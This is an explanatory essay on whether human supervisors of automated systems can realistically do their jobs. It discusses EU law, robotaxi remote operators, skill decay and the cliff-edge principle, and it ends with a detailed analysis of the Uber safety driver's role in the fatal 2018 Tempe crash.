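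Users can fill in the parts about oversight separately for three groups of people. Some supervisors, such as a radiologist correcting a report, check individual outputs as they appear. Others, often technicians, track the system's overall performance over days or weeks. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Separating the groups is useful because it is easy to give someone who checks individual outputs a duty that only someone who sees the combined results could perform. For example, a hiring manager who sees one applicant at a time cannot tell whether the software scores women lower on average.

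Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. The transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, and even less accurate if the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager oversees the scores of individual applicants, a technician monitors the overall results, and compliance officers assess possible unfairness.

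Filling in the template revealed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem for the other to deal with. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles in this case needed to be clearer. A test of one person's job can easily miss this risk, because each overseer could have enough time, skill and authority and still fail to act. When several people supervise a system, whoever assigns the roles therefore has to ask who acts first and how the others will know if that person has not acted.

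The completed form also lists the risk that inadequate scores will go undetected because there are many applicants and little time for oversight. It makes the hiring manager responsible to a group leader for finishing quickly, but the manager is also supposed to slow down and assess an applicant independently whenever the software's score looks unreliable. The form does not identify this as a conflict between duties. It also omits the number of applicants and the minutes available for each, so a reader cannot tell whether the manager's job is possible.

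The template is a good way to identify what needs measuring, but someone still has to take the measurements. The evidence for it is also limited. Members of the team that developed it filled in the four examples and report that it helped them notice risks, but they did not test whether organisations supervise AI better after using it.

### Who has to prove that people can do it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that whoever assigns a supervisory role should have to show that people can perform it. An assigner that has run no trials therefore can't justify the role by saying there is no evidence its supervisors will fail. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require. Such policies can do harm by creating a false sense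 of security and helping agencies and software vendors avoid accountability.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it should have empirical evidence that people can provide that oversight, for example from experiments. The public should then be able to review the agency's case, and the agency should need approval before it proceeds.

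Part of Green's reasoning about governments applies to any assigner. The assigner chooses the system, sets the workload and can run a trial before anyone is at risk. Supervisors can usually test the role only by doing it, and if they discover a problem by missing an error, someone else may already have been hurt. It is therefore reasonable to expect the assigner to provide the proof, since the assigner can get it more safely.

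The most obvious objection to testing is its cost. A small company may have nobody who can design an experiment, and Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about the rules could discourage such companies from using AI at all. New systems are also hard to test, because nobody yet knows what kinds of mistakes they make, and the errors planted in a test may be the wrong ones. Waiting for proof can also do harm. If a new diagnostic program is much more accurate than current practice, patients will suffer while the hospital delays the program to study its radiologists.

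Asking for more evidence when more is at stake partly answers the cost objection. A shop that uses AI to sort customers' emails could have a colleague recheck fifty of them one afternoon, but a hospital should do much more. Employers with similar systems could share their results. Langer and colleagues note that regulators may have to rely on analyses that combine many studies. Small companies could use these analyses too.

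For a new system, an assigner can collect evidence in stages. The benefits office could run its software alongside the existing process for a month without acting on the results, and use the mistakes it found to design the trial. It could then start with four caseworkers and reduce their number only if the evidence supported it. These steps would not reveal every kind of failure, but they would be better than assuming one person could cope.

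The argument from delay supports using the more accurate program, but it doesn't justify assuming that a radiologist can catch the program's errors. A hospital with good evidence about the software and none about its supervisors could adopt the software, say openly that nobody has shown the human check to work, and not hold the radiologist responsible for errors the check misses. Green would probably want more from a public agency, since an algorithm may be inappropriate for reasons other than accuracy. But this narrower rule would be enough to stop institutions from presenting an untested supervisor as a safeguard.

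### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the work between a system's provider, who develops it, and its deployer, who uses it and usually assigns the supervisor. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

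Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The wording is the same in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the dates are:

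- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and asylum.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The rules would therefore apply to an asylum caseworker in an EU country earlier than to a radiologist. They would not apply directly to a safety driver, because the Act leaves AI in cars mostly to vehicle law, which is to adopt similar requirements later.

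Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The rules will apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company could install a new copy of an unchanged older system in 2029 without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

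Providers and deployers already have a related duty to support the development of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The July amendment removed the requirement to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, whose software allocates work and can suspend workers' accounts. A platform must have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions on its workers, and must evaluate those effects at least every two years. The overseers must have competence, training, the authority to override decisions, and protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and a platform's exact duties depend on each country's law.

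The table compares these provisions with the six criteria.

| Criterion | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible duties | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Enough time and a sustainable workload | Nothing specific, unless "support" includes time | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Ability to detect errors | Competence and training, but no measured standard | Competence and training, but no measured standard |
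| Authority and information | Authority, with the means to interpret and override outputs | Authority to override decisions |
| Freedom to stop, escalate or refuse | The means to override and stop the system, but no protection for using them | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

The AI Act's biggest omission is that it sets no limit on the number of cases per supervisor and no minimum time for each. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". The benefits office could appoint a trained caseworker with full authority to change decisions, give her 400 cases a day and argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that support is not adequate if it leaves 72 seconds for a four-minute job, and that Article 14 calls for oversight to be effective. The regulator's reading seems better, but the Act is not explicit on the point. The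 Commission has to publish guidelines on applying both articles, which could settle the question.

Many companies may not yet be counting cases. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who holds the role, but it satisfies none of the six criteria.

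### Who must counter automation bias

The AI Act names automation bias only in its list of providers' duties. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers control only some of the causes of this bias, such as the design of the screen and the instructions. Deployers control others, including workload, training and working conditions. A prominent warning about automation bias, placed by the provider on every page of the benefits software, would do little for a caseworker with 72 seconds to read the page.

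Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a duty similar to that of providers, since a supervisor can hardly have the necessary training and support without some protection from automation bias, a risk the Act itself mentions. They also fear that providers will treat their own duty as merely a requirement to tell people that the bias exists. They argue that providers' measures should make the bias less likely, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. This interpretation is persuasive, but no court has yet had to rule on it.

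The Act may also miss some of the systems most likely to cause automation bias. A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. But a tool intended only as support can still sway the person using it. If the provider classifies it as not high-risk, Article 14 does not apply, and nobody has a duty under that article to warn the user about automation bias.

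Even clearer duties would be difficult to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the supervisor might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find this too costly to require for every high-risk system. They think it more practical for psychologists to review the working conditions, including when supervisors made their decisions. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so this evidence should often exist. In the benefits office, the logs would show a decision every 72 seconds, which reflects the workload the office set at least as much as the caseworker's attention.

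## Is a stop-gap role held to a different standard?

A trial shows whether people can supervise a system as it was during the trial. In a stop-gap role, the system will keep changing until it no longer needs the supervisor. These changes are a reason to test the role more than a permanent one, even though it is temporary.

### How stop-gap roles differ

A stop-gap supervisor's duties depend on what the machine cannot yet do, so an improvement to the software can replace a clear duty with a vague one that is harder to perform. In Koopman's example, the driver of a car that never stops at traffic lights by itself knows to brake at every red one. If the car stops at most of them, the driver has to spot the exceptions, and Koopman considers this car arguably more dangerous than the simpler one.

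Managers also expect automation to save them the supervisor's wages. Every improvement in the automation gives them a reason to cut staff, sometimes before anyone has worked out what the remaining job involves.

Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, found this pattern at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which wants all the work around its aircraft to be autonomous by 2050. They interviewed nine people who run its automation projects. Airport workers act as safety operators during pilot tests, and the project staff expect automation to replace them afterwards. Yet when asked what would happen if the equipment failed, some of the staff counted on people. For example, 26 employees had learned to use an autonomous wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction. Others thought proven technology would need no fallback.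 The project staff usually decide who will do what in a disruption only after the technology has passed its pilot, which some of them considered too late.

They also had no agreed way to tell when a pilot project should end, which one called the "million-dollar question". After an autonomous bus had driven the same route for ten months, some of those involved still did not think it was safe enough. The study covers a single airport and includes no interviews with safety operators, so it shows how planners think about these roles, not how well people perform them.

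### Who does this work

Some robotaxi companies still depend on safety drivers, who usually supervise one car each. In early 2026, Motional's cars typically had a human supervisor on board, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on letters from seven American companies developing self-driving vehicles.

Companies that remove the driver still employ remote operators, who give a car guidance when it cannot proceed or its software is unsure how to. In February 2026, about 70 of these operators were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an operator is on duty.

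About half of Waymo's remote operators work overseas. Some are in the Philippines, the company's chief safety officer told a Senate committee (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). They need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in February that only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States.

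Companies give these operators different levels of control. Tesla told the senator that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's operators give advice, which the car's software can reject. Some of its American staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said this had happened only in training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*).

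Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its operators can only advise. Some of them used to drive its vehicles, so they have moved from one stop-gap role to another. They work twelve-hour shifts, day or night, and leave their workstations during breaks. Aurora says it does not retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue.

A remote operator who advises an automated car without driving it can still cause harm. US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The car would probably have waited if the operator had given it correct information.

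None of the seven companies would disclose how often their operators intervene. May Mobility replied that its rate is "continually changing" because its technology is progressing quickly. That may well be true, but without the figure nobody outside the company can judge whether the operators have too much to do.

Drivers of partly automated cars do much the same job as safety drivers, but nobody pays them or limits their hours. Koopman points out that their cars can be hard to tell apart on the road from the more automated cars that safety drivers supervise. Many American state laws regulate only the more automated cars, and a company can avoid these laws by declaring that a person is supervising. Koopman calls this gap the "Level 2 loophole", after the industry's term for partial automation. It gives companies a legal reason to keep the supervisor, even if that person contributes little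 to safety.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Experiments on complacency suggest that people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. The remaining failures may also be more unusual. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo has expanded to 15 American cities and that its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle. A supervisor who has learned to expect earlier kinds of failure may not recognise these.

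An update can also leave the supervisor less time to react, even if the software fails no more often than before. In the earlier example, a safety driver who had to wait to see whether the software would brake for a stationary lorry had 1.5 seconds to react if it did not.

Suppose an update makes the software brake later and harder, at 5 metres per second squared instead of 3. At 54 km/h, it now starts braking 22.5 metres from the lorry. The driver needs the last 15 metres to stop, so only 7.5 metres remain, which the car covers in half a second. The software may recognise lorries as well as before, but the driver has lost two-thirds of the time to act.

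Remote operators face a different problem, because their employer can give them more vehicles when the software improves. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour, so an operator with 43 cars is busy for 43 minutes of every hour. If the software improves until each car needs half as much help, the company can assign 86 cars to each operator without raising the average workload. But the average doesn't reflect the risk of many cars needing help at once. If a power cut puts the traffic lights out and a tenth of the cars need help, each operator has about nine cars waiting instead of four.

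### How much practice keeps a skill

Supervisors also lose skills they seldom use, as Bainbridge warned. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, an AI system does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, and the worker then has to do the task alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker the rest of the time. The model uses these symbols:

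- π is the probability that the AI fails.
- h is the share of the work in which the worker is actively involved, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- φ is the rate at which the worker learns from being involved.
- γ is the rate at which the worker's skill erodes when the AI does the work.

Learning is proportional to φ × π × h, because the model assumes that people learn from work in which the AI sometimes fails. Erosion is proportional to γ × (1 − h). The worker's skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens when

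h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in one of their illustrations. If the AI fails 30% of the time, the worker has to be involved in

0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 67% of the work.

The table also gives the result for two lower failure rates. Its last column uses a variation from *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), which assumes that checking a correct output teaches the worker half as much as dealing with a failure.

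| How often the AI fails | Share of work needed to keep the skill | Share needed if checking correct outputs also teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 48% |
| 10% | 86% | 52% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% |

In the original model, rarer failures give the worker fewer chances to learn, so the worker has to do more of the work to stay competent. But the firm has less reason to involve the worker, because doing so lowers output and a reliable AI rarely needs a human to step in. Singh and colleagues find that if workers cannot move to another employer, the firm tends to involve them less as it expects fewer failures.

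These figures come from a model, not measurements. Nobody has estimated φ or γ for safety drivers, and the last column shows how much the results depend on what people learn from. If they learn half as much from correct outputs as from failures, the share of work they need hardly changes as failures become rarer. Bauer's own calculations put the share at 75% for software developers and 92% for radiologists, but the radiologists' figure falls to 67% under the same assumption. Bauer chose the inputs to roughly match published evidence and did not estimate them from data on workers' skills.

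There is some direct evidence that skills fade. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after they had become used to working with it. The share of these examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers dispute whether AI caused the fall.

The model also applies only to workers who are less capable than the AI is when it works properly. It assumes that more capable workers keep their skill, so the formula doesn't describe a safety driver in the early months of testing, when the person still drives better than the car. It becomes relevant later, around the time managers begin to think the driver matters less.

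Routing 98% of the work through a person would defeat the purpose of most automation. An assigner could provide practice elsewhere, for example in a simulator, though the model doesn't include this option. Without such practice, the assigner should assume that its supervisors' skills are fading and test them regularly.

### Is a temporary role a reason for leniency?

Companies can make a reasonable case for tolerating imperfect stop-gap roles. Simulations cannot reproduce everything that happens on a public road, so someone has to supervise the cars while companies develop them there. If regulators allowed no tests until safety drivers were nearly perfect, companies might never gather the evidence they need to remove the driver. Delay could also lead to more deaths. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) cites models suggesting that automated vehicles only slightly safer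 than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

An imperfect supervisor is also better than none. Suppose a test fleet's software makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year and the safety drivers correct 16 of them. Removing the drivers because they miss four would leave all 20 uncorrected.

That comparison assumes the cars would be on the road anyway. Often the safety driver is the company's main argument for putting them there. If so, the test should be compared with no test, or with a slower one on quieter roads. The company then has to justify the four uncorrected mistakes that result from testing the way it does.

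A short job does not make people more attentive, because their detection of rare signals declines within the first half hour of a watch. The total risk may also be large even if each driver's share is small. A hundred drivers who each work 1,000 hours in a six-month test spend 100,000 hours on the road, as many as one driver working 2,000 hours a year would spend in fifty years.

Roles meant to be temporary can also last a long time. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, describes the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, its partly automated driving system, in May 2016. The system had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. US safety regulators attributed the crash mainly to human error. Banks and colleagues warn that drivers in this position may end up with little control and all the accountability. Ten years after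 the crash, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system still requires constant supervision, as the senator's report notes. If a standard was acceptable only because the role would soon end, it should have been dropped long ago.

A short role justifies some leniency about burdens that fall mainly on the supervisor. A well-paid volunteer might reasonably accept dull work and awkward hours for three months but not for a whole career. But the criteria that protect other people on the road still apply in full.

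### The cliff-edge principle

Some researchers would avoid most stop-gap roles. Young and Stanton, who study human factors at the University of Southampton, propose that designers hold automation back until it can take over a task completely, then move straight to full automation. Under this "cliff-edge" principle, a sudden step replaces the gradual slope on which people do less and less but must still be ready to rescue the system.

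The principle allows automation of limited tasks that need little conscious thought or require a faster response than a person can manage. A car's stability control, which corrects skids, is an example. Young and Stanton object to automating part of a task that people perform consciously, such as driving, while expecting them to take back control at any moment.

Until full automation is ready, they would use the same sensors to help the driver. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The system could instead tell the driver how quickly the gap is closing, which people find hard to judge, and leave the driver to control the speed. Drivers would stay alert because they would still be driving. This is also their answer to the argument about saving lives, since better information could prevent some crashes without giving people a job they do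 badly.

The principle fits the evidence on attention and takeover well, but Young and Stanton are reviewing other people's research and do not compare the number of crashes under their approach with the number under gradual automation. Drivers might ignore the extra information, or rely on it and take more risks, as Young and Stanton acknowledge about systems that improve drivers' vision.

They also require automation to be perfectly reliable before it takes over, which is too strict. No car is perfectly reliable, and a very safe one could save many lives while its makers worked to eliminate the last failures. Young and Stanton expected it to be several decades before a car could drive without a human as backup. Waymo's cars already provide more than 400,000 rides a week, although they still have remote operators as backup.

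The work of those operators suggests that a better distinction is how quickly a person must respond. Someone advising a stationary car has time to look at the situation and think, unlike someone who must brake within a second. Partial automation is dangerous mainly because it can require a sudden rescue, but a system can depend on people without requiring one.

A company also has to find out whether its software is ready for the step. It can begin by running the software in the background while a person drives, and comparing its decisions with the driver's. This creates no supervisory role, because the driver is in control. But background testing cannot show how cyclists and other drivers would react to the software's driving, so the company will eventually need to let the software drive. The cliff-edge principle is therefore more convincing as a rule for cars on sale to the public than as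 a ban on safety drivers. It does put the burden on companies to show that they have learned all they can without a safety driver.

### Four extra conditions

A stop-gap role should meet the same six criteria as any other supervisory role. Because the system changes and it is uncertain when the role will end, it should meet four further conditions.

The assigner should state when the role will end or when someone will review it. A review date is usually safer than a fixed end date, which could tempt managers to remove the supervisor before the system is ready. The assigner should also say in advance what evidence would justify ending the role. Before the Schiphol bus pilot, for example, project staff could have agreed how many months of driving, and how few anomalies, would be enough. If the review finds that the role is still necessary, the assigner should justify it again as though it were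 new. After two or three extensions, it would be more honest to treat the role as permanent.

Every major change to the system calls for a new test. A change is major if it affects how often the system fails, what a failure looks like, how long the supervisor has to respond or what the supervisor has to do. The update that made the car brake later would count, even though it caused no new failures. Developers may release software every week and could not repeat a full trial that often, but they could recalculate the time available after each release, which takes minutes, and repeat the trial with drivers if that time had shrunk or the failures looked different.

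Nobody should merge two supervisors' duties without testing the combined role. Earlier results from two supervisors show only that two people could do the work. Uber left one operator to do the work of two in its test cars, but duties can also merge less obviously. Raising a remote operator's load from 43 cars to 86 combines two people's jobs, even if the job title and instructions stay the same. The new test should include moments when many cars need help at once.

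The system also needs a way to reach a safe state without the supervisor. Aurora says that if no remote operator answers, its lorry will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This makes a tired or distracted operator much less dangerous. But the senator's report points out that such designs assume the vehicle can get off the road without guidance, which may be what it needs help with. The companies also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car that passed the school bus followed it. Whoever assigns the role therefore has to test the safe state as well as the supervisor.

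This condition is hardest for safety drivers to satisfy, because they are there to catch failures the software does not detect. A car cannot pull over for a lorry it has not recognised. A camera that stops the car when the driver looks away would help with the driver's lapses but not the software's. The company could add a separate emergency-braking system with its own sensors, or drive slowly enough that a late response would rarely kill anyone. If neither is possible, it should test on a closed track.

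### The British user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides one legal answer to the problem of sudden takeovers in vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. The "user-in-charge" is the person who sits where they could take control but is not controlling the car while its self-driving feature is on. This person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, regulators can act against the company responsible for its self-driving system. The user still has other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive.

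The car can issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. Under the Act, the rules for authorising cars must give the user enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and be able to deal safely with a user who never responds. The user's immunity ends when they take control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first.

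A user-in-charge and a safety driver are in different positions if the car fails to recognise the lorry. The car issues no demand, so a user-in-charge who is looking at the scenery has committed no driving offence if the car hits the lorry. A safety driver doing the same might face prosecution.

The Act therefore protects people from having to make a sudden rescue and requires a safe state that does not depend on them. It leaves the length of the transition period to more detailed rules. Even a generous period would be too short for a few users, since by the earlier calculation one driver in a hundred needs more than 7.2 seconds. What the car does when nobody responds may therefore matter more than the exact length of the period.

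This immunity does not cover most people in today's stop-gap roles. Under the Act, a car is driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. That excludes safety drivers and drivers of partly automated cars, because such monitoring is their job. The law resembles the cliff-edge principle in this respect, because it relieves people of responsibility for the driving only once they no longer need to watch the car.

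Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee their journeys. This places the legal duty on an organisation, not just on the worker at the screen, and the organisation can hire more staff or take cars off the road. But the Act sets no limit on how many cars each worker may cover. The government said in 2025 that it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

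## Was the Uber safety driver's role in Tempe fair to assign?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of what Uber asked of her.

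### One job or four

At Vasquez's sentencing in 2023, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road, as TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports. Uber's operating procedures, according to the NTSB, gave her four duties:

- Monitor the road and the automated driving system.
- Take control in an emergency to avoid a collision.
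- Keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.
- Notice unusual events on the road or in the system's behaviour, and report them on a tablet mounted in the middle of the dashboard.

The prosecutor had a point about the first three, which all require watching the road and being ready to brake. Reporting events is different, because it means looking at a screen. Uber had originally given that job to a second operator, who sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and "tagged" anything of interest. In September and October 2017 it merged the two roles. Vasquez had begun her training as a tagger and switched to the combined role on 25 October. Uber told investigators that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that putting one operator in each car let it run more cars.

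### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's own data with video of the driver. Times are in seconds before impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
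| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

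Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

The engineers had added the one-second pause to prevent violent stops for false alarms. They expected the driver to take over during that second if the danger was real. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it was too late for that, so the software only began to slow the car.

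The one-second delay in braking probably mattered more than the missing alert. About nineteen minutes earlier, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after the car warned her that the system was disengaging, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact might have come too late. But the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 21, so full braking would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

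### Duties and time

The tagging duty conflicted mildly with watching the road. Uber told operators to tag events only when driving conditions made it safe, and limited tagging on the move to one or two touches of the screen. These rules gave priority to watching the road but did not remove the conflict, because an operator still had to judge that the road was safe before looking away. The NTSB concluded that combining two operators' jobs into one had increased the demands on the driver and removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard.

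Uber may never have tested the merged role. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, by Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, describes a call to the police from a technical programme manager at Uber. He reportedly said that Uber had moved to single operators without an approved safety assessment, and that its safety manual made safe operation the driver's "sole responsibility" even as the company added other work. This is a defendant's summary of an informant's claims, but the NTSB independently found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

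Whether the driver had enough time depends on when she could have seen Herzberg. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg, and an attentive driver would normally have been watching that part of the road from then on. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. That leaves just under 2 seconds to start braking, or 3.5 if the driver had noticed Herzberg as soon as the radar did. The NTSB's report rounds this to between 2 and 4 seconds.

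This method is slightly too strict, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. At 20 metres per second, the car needed about 22 metres to stop. A driver coming out of the bend could therefore have taken

(74 − 22) ÷ 20 = 2.6 seconds

to start braking. Volvo's simulations of the crash support the higher figure. Automatic braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact, or 2.5 seconds after the bend, avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

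Drivers in simulator studies take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and by the earlier calculation about 44% would need more than 2.6 seconds. But many of those drivers were doing something else beforehand, so a driver with her eyes on the road and a foot above the brake should be faster. The NTSB therefore had good reason to conclude that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

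That conclusion matters for judging Vasquez, but it is not enough to justify the role. If a role is meant to protect other people on the road, nearly every qualified driver must be able to perform it with time to spare, and 2.6 seconds leaves hardly any. Uber also expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misjudged an object. This reduced the time further, because a driver who waits to be sure uses up part of the 2.6 seconds.

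### Workload and detection

Uber allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours a day. It recommended a break after two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half. Attention usually fades within half an hour, long before either break. The work was also repetitive. The test route was an 11-mile loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode.

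These hours were too long for the role to pass the workload criterion, but they do not explain the crash. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks to detect the software's mistakes. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and on a closed course they had to respond to motorised dummies that stepped into the road. This shows that new operators could spot a pedestrian when they were expecting a test, but not how many they would spot on their seventy-third trip around the loop.

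The company could have found out, because a camera in each car filmed the driver. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In Tempe, 16 supervisors were responsible for 254 operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

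Those 18 cases should have prompted Uber to check its other drivers. Kratter and Morrison say that operators had also fallen asleep at the wheel, and that two years before the crash, the manager who called the police had proposed ways to prevent inattention. They also say Uber wrote and then removed software to warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. If these claims are true, Uber knew about the complacency and rejected some of the remedies.

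### Authority, information and freedom to stop

Vasquez had all the authority she needed. She could take control at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob.

She had much less information. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing told her that the software had gone four seconds without settling on a classification for Herzberg. The driver could see the road, so she did not need the software's classification to brake for a pedestrian. But a display of what the software had recognised would have shown her when not to trust it.

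Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. The NTSB accepted that there were technical reasons but criticised Uber for not replacing everything it had removed. According to Kratter and Morrison, Uber had told its drivers that Volvo's systems were always on. A driver who believed this would have thought the car had a backup that did not exist, and might reasonably have felt less need to watch the road constantly.

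Uber did best on the freedom to stop criterion. In February 2018 it reminded supervisors that tired operators should go home if necessary, without being disciplined, and two days before the crash Vasquez had called in sick with a headache. Uber also encouraged operators to report their own mistakes. But using a phone was grounds for dismissal, so an operator who kept reaching for one out of boredom had a strong reason not to report it. Staff had no formal way to ask for testing to be suspended on safety grounds.

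The role was therefore unfair to assign, whatever Vasquez did in it. Uber had not shown that drivers could catch its software's mistakes throughout a shift, left them little time to do so and withheld information they needed. According to 12News, the prosecutor, Brady, told the court that Uber relied on Vasquez to be its "eyes and ears", which makes these failings more serious.

### What was Vasquez looking at?

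Vasquez spent almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

She was not tagging when the crash happened. She had not touched the tablet for nineteen minutes, and it showed nothing that required a response. Streaming service records show that her account was playing the television programme *The Voice* throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

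Her lawyers dispute this in a letter to prosecutors, *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022). They say that she was only listening to the programme. They also say that her personal phone, which had a gold case, was on the passenger seat, and that the phone by her right knee was her black work phone. Uber allegedly required operators to follow Slack messages from headquarters on that phone and reprimanded those who did not answer promptly. The lawyers also say that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts or shows to stay alert.

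Some physical evidence supports this account. The lawyers say that the police found the streaming app only on the gold phone, and that video shows Vasquez putting a black phone by her knee. But she told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat, that her personal phone was in her purse, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data contradict the last claim. Her mistakes about where the phones were make it harder to rely on her account, but they do not prove that she was watching television. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the matter.

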